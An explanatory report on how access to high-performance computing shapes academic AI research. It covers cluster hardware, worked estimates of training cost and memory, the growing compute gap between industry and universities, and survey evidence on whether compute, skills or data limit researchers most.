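# Access to high-performance computing in academic AI research and its uneven effect across disciplines

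## What high-performance computing is and what AI research uses it for

High-performance computing (HPC) uses many processors, linked into one machine and shared by many users, for calculations that would take a desktop computer too long. Universities and government laboratories have run such machines for decades, mainly to simulate things like weather, molecules and stars. AI researchers now want time on them too, because building an AI model takes a very large number of simple arithmetic operations. Researchers call the processing power available for a calculation "compute" and measure it in operations or hours of processor time.

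The companies that build the largest AI models have far more compute than universities do. This gap is called the "compute divide", a phrase that also covers the gaps between richer and poorer universities or countries. Researchers disagree about how much the divide matters. Part of the disagreement is about how many processors a project needs and for how long, which is fairly easy to work out once you understand the hardware.

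### How a cluster works

A cluster is a single HPC installation, such as the one a university runs for its own staff. It consists of separate computers called nodes, each about as powerful as a high-end workstation. According to the University of Leeds' *HPC architecture*, a standard node on the university's Aire cluster has 168 cores (the units that carry out instructions), and some nodes have extra memory for jobs that need it.

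A fast network separates a cluster from a room full of good PCs. When a researcher splits one calculation across fifty nodes, each node repeatedly needs results from the others, and a slow connection leaves expensive processors waiting. Clusters therefore use fast links such as InfiniBand. They also need shared storage that many nodes can read and write at once. The University of Kansas, for instance, runs its high-speed storage over the same InfiniBand links. Its user guide describes using the cluster either as one large machine or to run many small, separate tasks. Training a large AI model is the first kind of work and depends heavily on the network. Running a finished model over a million documents is closer to the second, and a cluster with mediocre links can do it well.

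Users of an HPC system connect to a login node, write a short script that states what to run and what hardware it needs, and submit it to a scheduler, commonly Slurm. The scheduler holds the job in a queue until enough compute nodes are free. Most HPC systems are fully loaded most of the time, so waiting is normal. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Introduction to HPC* notes that the scheduler also stops one group from taking over the whole machine. The university's new HPC users now come from educational psychology and philosophy as well as chemistry.

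Most AI work runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which began as chips for drawing 3D scenes. An ordinary processor (a CPU) executes a few tens of instruction sequences at once, each as fast as possible, while a GPU executes thousands at once, each more slowly, but does much more work in total. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to programming its chips explains that this difference arises because GPUs use more of their transistors for arithmetic, while CPUs use more for storing data close by and managing the flow of instructions.

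That trade suits AI models because they consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which break up into huge numbers of independent sums. Doubling the sides of two square matrices also increases the arithmetic eightfold but the data to be moved only fourfold, so bigger models keep the chips busier. But programmers have to write software specially for GPUs, and each GPU has its own limited memory, 80 gigabytes on the H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip for data centres. AI training can also use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while many scientific simulations need double precision (64-bit arithmetic), so a machine that suits one can be a poor choice for the other.

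### Where researchers get compute

The nearest source of computing power is the researcher's own laptop or workstation, which can do more than one might expect. *LLMQ* (2025), a software project for training on consumer hardware, adapted a 7-billion-parameter model to school mathematics problems in about 30 minutes on one high-end gaming graphics card, or 90 minutes on a cheaper one.

The next option is a campus cluster, where time is often free or heavily subsidised. At the University of Florida, a research group can buy five years of priority on one GPU for $1,200, or about three cents an hour if the GPU runs constantly. Central funds cover power, cooling and staff. But many researchers have no campus cluster. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) cites a study of Wisconsin in which large research universities held most of the machines and smaller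 institutions rarely ran their own, and it connects this pattern with where active HPC research happens. Researchers without a cluster can apply for a grant of computing time, called an allocation, at a national facility, which is publicly funded and open to people from many institutions.

Anyone with a budget can also rent machines in the cloud. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open language models, priced an H100 GPU at $2 per hour. Researchers usually request and receive computing time in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour.

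The last option is a paid connection to a company's model, which runs on the company's hardware. It requires almost no local compute and gives access to the strongest models available, but it doesn't let researchers inspect how they work. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three levels of openness. Researchers can do little more than query closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama come as files that researchers can run and adapt locally, generally without the exact training data. Open-recipe models such as Olmo add the data mixtures and the code, so that others can study the training. A scientist who wants to know why a model learned something needs an open-recipe model, and probably needs to train a few models as well.

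Small projects often mix these sources. The main training run for *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a language model for Tamil, used rented GPUs. The team did most of the later work on two small machines of its own and paid for access to company models that generated and judged data. Compute credits and paid services cost about $13,900.

### Training, fine-tuning and inference

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it predicts the next piece of text. Each piece, called a token, is typically a word or part of a word. During training, software repeatedly feeds the model tokens and adjusts all its parameters to improve its predictions. A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then reused by many people. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. Inference is running the finished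 model without adjusting its parameters.

The three need very different amounts of computing. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours used to develop the Olmo 3 models. The 7-billion-parameter base model took 246,513 GPU-hours. Turning it into a version that follows instructions took another 4,169, under 2% as much, and a version that reasons at length before answering took 10,046. These are large numbers for fine-tuning because the developers were making general-purpose assistants, whereas a chemist adapting a model to one kind of data may need only an afternoon of computing.

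Inference takes little compute per token, but a project that only runs models can still need a lot of compute if it processes enough tokens. Olmo 3 also used 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, just to generate training data with existing models. Those hours are not directly comparable with the other figures, because Frontier's chips are weaker and each half of a chip counts as one GPU.

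### A worked example

Suppose a university group wants to train a language model with 7 billion parameters from scratch, on 140 billion tokens of text. The standard estimate of the work is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token, which How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives in full. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, making 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This adds 4 operations per parameter because it needs two further matrix products of the same size, one to work out the changes for the current layer and one to pass the error back to the layer before. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave the rule in this form. The rule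 leaves out some operations, and a fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) came to 1.12 times the estimate for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 1.20 times for the 70-billion-parameter version.

For the example, 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹¹) is about 5.9 × 10²¹ operations. EleutherAI's *transformer math* converts this to time by dividing by the number of GPUs and the speed each one actually reaches. An H100 has an advertised peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but real training runs fall well short of that. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta got 380 to 430 trillion when it trained its largest Llama 3 model. At 400 trillion (4 × 10¹⁴) useful operations a second, the job takes about 4,100 GPU-hours, or three weeks on eight GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs roughly $8,200.

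The speed is the least certain number here, and it depends a good deal on skill and software. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reported 558 trillion operations a second on the same chip, which would cut the three weeks to about 15 days. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which used the public supercomputer MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, reached about 20% of peak speed, and at that rate the job would take six weeks. Newer chips help, but not always as much as their specifications suggest. In *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (2026), a slightly larger run than this one took about eight days on eight of NVIDIA's B200s. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives about 470 trillion operations a second for the still newer B300, which is 21% of its peak and hardly more than Meta managed on H100s.

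Memory sets a separate limit, and it can rule a job out however patient the researcher is. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, the finished model occupies 14 GB. It needs some more for working data while it runs, but it fits on one good card. Training needs much more room. With Adam, a common optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), *ZeRO* (2019) counts 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks these down as follows:

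| What the GPU must hold | Bytes per parameter | For 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters, at 16 bits | 2 | 14 GB |
| The gradients (the direction in which each should change) | 2 | 14 GB |
| A more precise copy of the parameters | 4 | 28 GB |
| The optimiser's running averages | 8 | 56 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

An 80 GB card cannot hold 112 GB, so the group must either split the job across several cards with fast links between them or use methods that save memory. The gaming-card result shows that these methods work, so the limit in the table applies only to the standard method.

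A group with one eight-GPU node can therefore run a respectable experiment, though a small one by current standards. The 140 billion tokens follow a well-known ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and developers now go far beyond it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) quotes a figure of 5.93 trillion tokens for the main training stage of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, which is 42 times as many. The model's 246,513 GPU-hours would occupy the eight-GPU node for three and a half years. The 32-billion-parameter version used 1,024 H100s for about 56 days and cost about $2.75 million.

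These figures also leave out experiments, comparisons and failed runs. Morrison and colleagues found that these took 82% of the GPU-hours in developing Olmo 3, and the final training runs took the other 18%. In a smaller project, *LinMix* (2026), which studied how to mix training data, one run of a 4-billion-parameter model used 1,700 GPU-hours and the whole project used about 51,000, so a budget for that run alone would have covered about 3% of the computing.

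However, costs are falling. Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University used consumer graphics cards and 8-bit arithmetic to train a 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens for about $6,900 of computing. This took nearly three times as many operations as the worked example. They still needed 96 of those cards for the second stage, and an investment firm helped to supply them.

The US National Science Foundation workshop report *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) predicted that few researchers would need hundreds of GPUs for weeks, while many would need four to eight for interactive work.

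### How fast the gap is growing

*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent attempt to measure the high-performance computing that American universities have. It covers more than 50 leading institutions and draws on university web pages, company announcements and the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. It includes systems that can perform at least 100 trillion operations a second or have at least 100 GPUs, and excludes temporary cloud credits. The speed threshold is low for AI, since a single H100 GPU passes it in 16-bit arithmetic.

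The survey found that between 2020 and 2025, capacity grew by about 18% a year at universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry, which multiplied it by roughly 2.3, 6 and 18 over the five years. The survey puts the combined sustained speed of all the campus systems at about 50 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second), while El Capitan, the government machine at the top of the ranking, reaches 1,742.

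The ordering is believable, but the exact rates should be treated with caution. Shu and colleagues give no yearly data to support them, and their example of the 43% rate doesn't match it. The leading government machine went from 0.20 exaflops (thousands of petaflops) in 2020 to 1.74 in 2024, which is about 72% a year. They also mix speeds measured at different numerical precisions. Their industrial examples include NVIDIA's Eos at 18.4 exaflops, a figure for 8-bit numbers, but it scores only 0.12 exaflops on the double-precision test used for the TOP500.

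*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a separate dataset of 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, against 1.9-fold for the public sector, and industry's share of total performance rose from 40% to 80%. The data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and group universities with governments, so they cannot confirm the 18% figure.

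Whether researchers have enough compute depends on the work they want to do. The size of El Capitan may not matter to a group that fine-tunes small models. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reports that 57.4% of the people it polled in language technology said they had been unable to run some experiments for lack of computing resources, while 36.2% reported no shortage. Access to enough compute therefore varies even within one field that uses a lot of it. The question is whether compute or something else limits academic AI research first, and how the answer varies by researcher and discipline.

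## The case that lack of compute holds academic AI research back

Researchers who see compute as the main limit on academic AI argue that universities can no longer build the large models the field now depends on. They also argue that academics therefore pick topics that fit their hardware, which narrows the range of research, and that the public loses independent experts who could test what companies say about their systems. The evidence is strongest for the first claim.

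### Who builds the largest models

Nearly all of the best-known AI models now come from companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, draws on a list of "notable" models kept by the research group Epoch AI. A model can qualify by, for example, advancing the state of the art, drawing many citations or being historically important. The list has 95 models for 2025: 87 from industry, five from companies and universities together, two from other organisations and one from a university.

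The count probably understates what academics contributed. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) counts a model as joint work only if each side supplied at least 30% of the authors, so one professor on a large company team isn't counted. Epoch AI also chooses the models by hand. But neither point could account for the whole gap of 87 to one.

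University labs built around 65% of the quarter of models that used the most compute for their time in the early 2010s, and about 10% in the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). Teams drawn only from industry built about 81% in 2022. The paper uses an earlier version of the same data, with about 650 models, and leaves out those that qualified only because many people used them, since that criterion favours companies. The largest language or image-style model that an academic team had led, a protein model called ProtT5-XXL, ran on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and still used less than 1% of the compute of the largest company model.

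Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware reported in papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. Teams with an industry author used hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams, and around 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. Some industry teams, though, used much the same hardware as university teams. The factor of five is rough, because it seems to be a ratio of averages, which a few huge projects can raise, and because the paper gives the sample size as 2,333 papers in one place and 519 in another.

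The gap between whole organisations looks far larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts the computing power of one company laboratory, Google DeepMind, at the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s in late 2025.

None of this proves that academics wanted to build large models and couldn't. Besiroglu and colleagues list lack of money, engineers and data centres among the reasons for the divide, but also point out that academics have broader interests and that many of their projects need little compute. A 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson gives better evidence of a shortage: Canadian academics' demand for GPUs on their national computing platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only 20% of it. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the research confirmed the worry that academics "would get priced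 out".

### What academics can train on their own hardware

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed academics about their hardware and then measured what it could do. The April 2024 survey reached 50 researchers, about 60% of them PhD students, at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and better-equipped ones could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre chip, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

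In a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. Some complained of waiting two or three days for GPUs, and 41% said their cluster could not spread one job over several nodes, which rules out many larger models. But the sample is small, and it was recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so people who are short of GPUs may have been more inclined to answer.

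The second half of the study is more solid. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps for well-known models on different machines and used those times to estimate how long a full run would take. They kept the original training recipe and looked for the fastest way to run it. Some of the time savings came from software that uses the chip more efficiently, and others came from splitting the model's data across GPUs, moving some of it to ordinary memory, or recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. The table gives the estimated days to train five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models made for research.

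| Parameters | 8 RTX 3090s (gaming cards) | 4 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 410 million | 19 | 12 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 18 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 177 | 71 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,250 | 170 | 32 |

Pythia's developers trained its 1-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in three days, or 192 GPU-days. "$100K or 100 Days" reports that four A100s can train the same model in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, but would need 41 days without a search for efficient settings. In the same study, a $130,000 machine with four H100s takes eight days to train the model, and a $4,000 machine with two gaming cards takes 108.

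These results weaken the claim that academics can't train models from scratch. A well-equipped group can train a 1-billion-parameter model on four GPUs in less than three weeks, but research usually requires several runs. Comparing five versions of that model, one after another, would occupy the same GPUs for 90 days, and a single run of the 6.9-billion-parameter model would take nearly six months.

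Renting compute in the cloud doesn't solve the problem for most academic researchers. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a machine with eight A100s cost under $200,000 to buy, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Universities therefore tend to own their hardware, and a group can't easily add more for one ambitious project.

### Who lost ground after 2012

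The best-known evidence that the need for compute changed who does AI research comes from conference papers, which matter more than journal articles in computer science. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) covers 171,394 papers from 57 leading conferences between 2000 and 2019, with 10 of the conferences in AI and 47 in other parts of computer science.

The study took 2012 as the turning point. That year a program called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in pictures, by using GPUs to train a deep neural network. Researchers soon adopted the method, known as deep learning. Few people had expected the result, so universities could not have prepared for it, which makes a before-and-after comparison more trustworthy.

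To estimate who would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off, Ahmed and Wahed used a statistical method called generalised synthetic control. It extracts common trends from the 47 other conferences, measures how closely each AI conference followed them before 2012, and uses both to project the AI conferences forward. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and projected numbers of papers.

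| Group | Average papers per conference per year, all 57 conferences | Estimated change per AI conference per year after 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | 23 | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 67 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | 35 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 32 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 20 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 22 | −6 |

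The university ranks come from the QS World University Rankings. The changes are relative to the projection, so a group with a negative change may still have published more AI papers than before as the conferences grew. Dividing one column by the other would be misleading because the averages include conferences outside AI.

The main pattern held up when Ahmed and Wahed tested it in other ways. They found no effect when they used 2009 as a false start date for the change, or when they looked at software engineering conferences instead. The loss for universities ranked 201–300 stayed at about 14 or 15 papers whether they used an older edition of the ranking or a different ranking. The results for the middle groups are less certain. The main analysis counts a paper once for every group that has an author on it. When Ahmed and Wahed instead divided credit for each paper among its authors, the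 top 50 still gained, but every other group of universities showed a loss, including those ranked 51–200.

Much of the elite universities' gain came from papers written with companies. Firms published about 41 more papers with universities per conference each year, but only eight more on their own. About 26 of those 41 additional joint papers involved a top-50 university, and four involved a university ranked 301–500.

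### Whether compute was the cause

The comparison shows that the rise of deep learning favoured large firms and elite universities, but not why. Ahmed and Wahed had no data on any university's computing power, so they inferred its role in two ways.

The first analysis used OpenAI's estimates of the compute behind each year's best-known AI models. As that figure rose after 2012, firms' share of AI conference papers rose strongly, elite universities' share rose a little, and lower-ranked universities' share fell. However, the compute figure is the same for every organisation in a given year, so anything else that grew in AI over the same period, such as salaries or commercial interest, would produce a similar pattern. The value for 2019 also makes up about 85% of the total for all 20 years, so the result depends heavily on the end of the period.

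They then compared the words in different groups' abstracts, giving more weight to words that were frequent in one group's papers but not common everywhere. At AAAI, a large AI conference, the technology firms wrote the most about deep learning. Firms and elite universities mentioned GPUs more than lower-ranked universities did, and lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and the cost of computation. A lack of compute at lower-ranked universities could explain this pattern, but a department with plenty of GPUs and nobody trained in deep learning would also write about older methods.

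Ahmed and Wahed name the main alternative explanations themselves. Companies were hiring AI specialists away from universities, including 180 faculty members in North America between 2004 and 2018, and they owned large datasets that nobody else could use. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* likewise attributes the companies' lead to a combination of data, computing power and skilled people. These advantages are hard to separate because they reinforce each other. Good researchers go where the GPUs are, and organisations with good researchers have more reason to buy GPUs. Ahmed and Wahed claim only that compute explains part of the divergence. Their evidence supports that, but it can't show how large that part is.

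### How research topics shift

If academics lack compute, we would expect them to move away from topics that need a lot of it. Besiroglu and colleagues looked for this pattern in about 1.2 million publications from the 25 largest subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. Where words such as "GPU", "large-scale" and "billion" became 10% more common in abstracts, the share of papers from purely academic teams fell by 1.7%, and by 2.8% in language modelling. The measure is crude because the word list also includes everyday words such as "size", "days" and "expensive", but varying the list gave broadly similar results.

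They predicted that academics would increasingly study finished models that companies had released. Their example was BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers studying it more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, about 3% of the conference's papers.

Later data fit the prediction. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined about 6,500 papers on foundation models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The senior author worked at a university in 4,851 of them and at a company in 1,425, so academics haven't abandoned the subject. But only 13.3% of the papers dealt with pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. Most dealt with adapting or running finished models, and Meta's open-weight Llama models were used most. Only pre-training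 papers reported significantly more GPUs than the others. The typical accepted paper used four.

Whether this harms science depends on what goes unstudied. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that connects images with text. Researchers at first credited its success largely to its contrastive loss, a training rule that rewards the model for matching each picture with the right caption. Controlled experiments published in 2023 showed that the rule mattered less than they had thought. These experiments required training comparable models from scratch, and in the meantime other researchers had built on the wrong explanation. Academics are well placed to run such checks, because a company with a successful model has little reason to pay for experiments that show which parts were unnecessary.

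### Independent scrutiny of commercial systems

Besiroglu and colleagues make the fullest argument that the public also loses out. Companies test their own models, partly because a safer model is often a better product. But their incentives to test are weaker than in most industries, since customers and regulators find the risks of AI hard to judge. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, also fall on people who never bought the product. A company that tests for longer may also lose the market to a faster rival.

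Academics, especially those with tenure, have more freedom than industry researchers to publish bad news. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, after which Google reportedly dismissed an employee who had co-written it. Academics would have less to lose by publishing such a paper, though theirs would not necessarily be better. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the concern as one of academic freedom, since researchers may be formally free to investigate the most powerful systems but lack the means to do so.

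Companies are also less open than academic teams about how they build their models. In a small sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced a new model, Besiroglu and colleagues found that 81% of purely academic teams released their code, and they estimate from a statistical model that about 49% of purely industrial teams did. Stanford HAI reports that, of the 95 notable models of 2025, developers released 80 without their training code and only four with fully open code. According to Fudan University's commentary on the same report, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

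However, secrecy and lack of compute are different problems. A university with 10,000 more GPUs could study large open-weight models from the inside, or train its own models to learn where a fault comes from, but it still couldn't inspect a closed model without permission. Besiroglu and colleagues accept this, and besides public computing they recommend independent audits and schemes that give researchers controlled access to company models. Lost scrutiny is therefore a good reason to want capable outsiders, but it only partly justifies buying universities more hardware.

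### Gaps between universities and between countries

Averages for academia hide large differences in access to compute. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents taught at an American liberal arts college with no cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming graphics cards. A Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share a system with 10,000 H100s.

In the United States, the gap in research spending between the best-funded and worst-funded computing departments is growing. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that in the most recent year, spending at the 90th percentile of departments that award PhDs rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. They also compared 146 universities in the top category for research activity. In states that qualify for a federal programme to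 strengthen research in places that win few grants, the median university spent $6.1 million on computing research, compared with $14.9 million in the other states. Research spending affects who can buy GPUs and employ staff to run them, although it isn't a direct measure of access.

The differences between countries are even larger. Human Progress quotes Epoch AI's finding that the United States owned about 75% of the AI supercomputing power in its 2025 dataset and China 15%. Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025 is also concentrated in these two countries, with 50 from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France and Canada. Companies own most of the computing power, so the national shares don't measure what a professor in each country can use.

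Figures for Africa suggest how little compute may be left for researchers elsewhere. *LLM Harms* (2025) puts the continent's share of the world's AI compute at under 1% and describes researchers there as dependent on occasional grants of cloud credit. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) reports that only 5% of Africa's AI researchers have the computing power they need for complex tasks, and that researchers there wait six days for a round of results that takes 30 minutes in rich countries. Both papers repeat these numbers from other reports, so the numbers should be treated as rough. But such a delay would matter even to someone with modest needs, because most research proceeds by trying something, looking at the result and trying again.

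### Whether academics need large amounts of compute

An obvious objection is that plenty of good AI research needs little compute. Academics can work on theory, design tests, build datasets, find more efficient methods or study how people use AI. Allen and Taufer note that researchers short of resources have often come up with ideas that companies later scaled up. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers on language technology, makes a related point in its title. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4, a company model with nearly 90 times as many parameters, on several benchmarks, largely because of better selection of its training data.

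Those who stress compute accept this objection but reply that it doesn't help with questions about large models themselves. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argue that some abilities and faults appear only in large enough models, so researchers with small models may never see them. Academics who work on company models also depend on what the companies choose to release. Even Olmo is expensive by university standards, since its 32-billion-parameter version cost millions of dollars to train.

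The reply is convincing for research on how training shapes a model, which often requires training several models and comparing them. It is much weaker for research that tests finished models, where a few GPUs or paid access to a model may be enough. Most academics currently do work that needs less compute. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 70–80% used their GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, inference and training small models, and 17% pre-trained models with under 1 billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude from the satisfaction ratings that most respondents would run more compute-intensive experiments if they had the hardware. This fits the view that compute is the limit, although few researchers would turn down more GPUs even if it were not.

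## The case that skills, data and colleagues matter more

Researchers who doubt that compute is the main limit point out that most AI projects are small. Even the typical foundation-model paper in Hao and colleagues' study used only four GPUs. A historian who wants to transcribe old letters has little reason to train a large model, because a company or a public laboratory has already trained one. The historian may lack a colleague who can adapt the model and spot its mistakes, or a clean set of letters to test it on, or may not know that such a model exists.

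### What stays scarce when models are free to reuse

Running a trained model takes little equipment. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer GPU are a year or less behind the strongest models. Many scientists don't need their own GPU because they use a chatbot that runs on a company's hardware. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use.

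All three authors work for OpenAI, one as a contractor, and scientists who join such a plan may not be typical. Google's data also look rather different. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) cites a sample of Gemini conversations in which data analysis and modelling made up 42%. Analysis often produces code that scientists have to run somewhere, so those who rely on a chatbot may still need a cluster.

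Skill also affects how much a researcher gets out of a given machine. Khandelwal and colleagues more than halved the training time on the same four GPUs by searching for efficient settings, so tuning the software helped more than doubling the hardware would have. Few scientists have been taught how to do this. Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Revolutionizing Science. Are Scientists Ready?* (2024) describes Jian Gao and Dashun Wang's analysis of tens of millions of papers. They concluded that AI could benefit nearly every discipline but that scientists in most of them lack the skills to use it properly.

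One argument is that extra GPUs can't make up for data that nobody has collected or organised. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* calls the main barriers social and institutional, and gives the example of a cancer study with 10,000 genes but only 100 patients. With so many variables and so few patients, a model easily finds patterns that are due to chance. Combining datasets would help, but it is slow. The paper cites a project that spent 329.5 hours over six months reconciling nine files from a cancer imaging archive, and found only 41 fields that at least three of the files shared. Universities give little credit for this work in hiring and promotion, so researchers have little incentive to do it.

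The pattern of AI's successes gives this view some support. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), most AI models made for science come from academic and government institutions, whereas companies dominate general-purpose AI. Stanford HAI also finds that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields with strong data infrastructure, such as structural biology, physics, chemistry and materials science. However, several of these fields have also used large computers for decades, so this clustering doesn't separate the effect of data from that of compute. The best-known success, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't separate them either. It relied on millions of protein sequences and on CASP, a recurring contest that gave the field one problem and one way of scoring answers, but its developer, Google DeepMind, also had plenty of compute.

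Colleagues matter because most scientists hear about methods from outside their field through them. A biologist who has never heard that a model can count cells in an image won't apply for GPU-hours to run one. In *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research*, Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2023) use the term "about-knowledge" for a rough sense of what another field can do and how its people work, without being able to do that work. They argue that scientists pick this up from collaborators and nearby colleagues, and their study of publications found that scientists who had previously worked with computer scientists were more likely to take up AI.

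If they are right, surveys of obstacles undercount the people who lack the means to use AI, because those who don't know what it could do for them can't report the lack. Bianchini and colleagues note that scientists with no experience of AI mostly said they didn't find it useful for their research, although some of them will have been right.

### The Georgetown survey

The main evidence from AI researchers is a survey by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*. The team, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, listed 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and added 3,894 in industry whom it found through LinkedIn. It sent most of the invitations in June 2022 and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia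 and 29% in industry.

Gelles and colleagues asked each respondent about the project from the previous five years that had contributed most to their field. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute and 51% of unique data. The survey also asked what respondents would spend the extra money on first if their current project's budget doubled. About half would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

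Over the previous two years, respondents had also turned down or abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or available researchers than because they lacked compute, and 43% had never turned down a project for lack of compute.

Academics and industry researchers also reported similar GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects, although the academics had paid less. Both groups were about equally worried that a shortage of compute would limit their future contributions. Researchers who used more compute were more worried, and the academics who used the most were the most worried. Gelles and colleagues conclude that compute limits a small minority of AI researchers, notably those who build foundation models. They warn that offering all researchers more compute could widen the gap between light and heavy users, because heavy users would take it up first.

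### Problems with the Georgetown survey

The 533 responses amount to less than 2% of the names on the two lists. The direction of any resulting bias is hard to judge, since people short of GPUs and people annoyed by all the talk about GPUs both had a reason to answer. Gelles and colleagues report that the academic email addresses came from universities across the world rankings, but that count covers everyone they invited, not just those who replied. The academic list also includes only people who had found enough compute to publish in leading venues, so it omits anyone who gave up earlier.

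The 90% figure for skill and the 52% figure for compute are not quite comparable either, because every project needs skill, while the compute question asked about "large amounts". Half of AI researchers said their most significant project depended on large amounts of compute, which could just as well support the case that compute matters more. The budget question has a similar weakness. Among academics, 82% used hardware on their own premises, compared with 52% in industry, and academics often pay little or nothing for it. A group with free access to a campus cluster would naturally spend new money on people, even if it waited days for its jobs to start.

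The finding on GPU-hours is probably the least reliable, because an hour on an H100 can be worth many hours on a gaming card. Gelles and colleagues acknowledged the problem but preferred GPU-hours to cost, partly because 332 respondents could estimate their hours and only 261 could estimate their spending. Finding no statistically significant difference in a sample of this size also doesn't show that the two groups were equal. And because every respondent counts once, the result doesn't measure how much compute a few company laboratories hold.

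A deeper problem is that researchers choose topics that suit the compute they have. In an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita explain the low level of worry by saying that academics with little compute had already settled into subfields and projects that didn't need much. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that there were several lifetimes' worth of them. A researcher's lack of concern could therefore mean either that compute matters little to their work or that they chose their work to fit the compute available.

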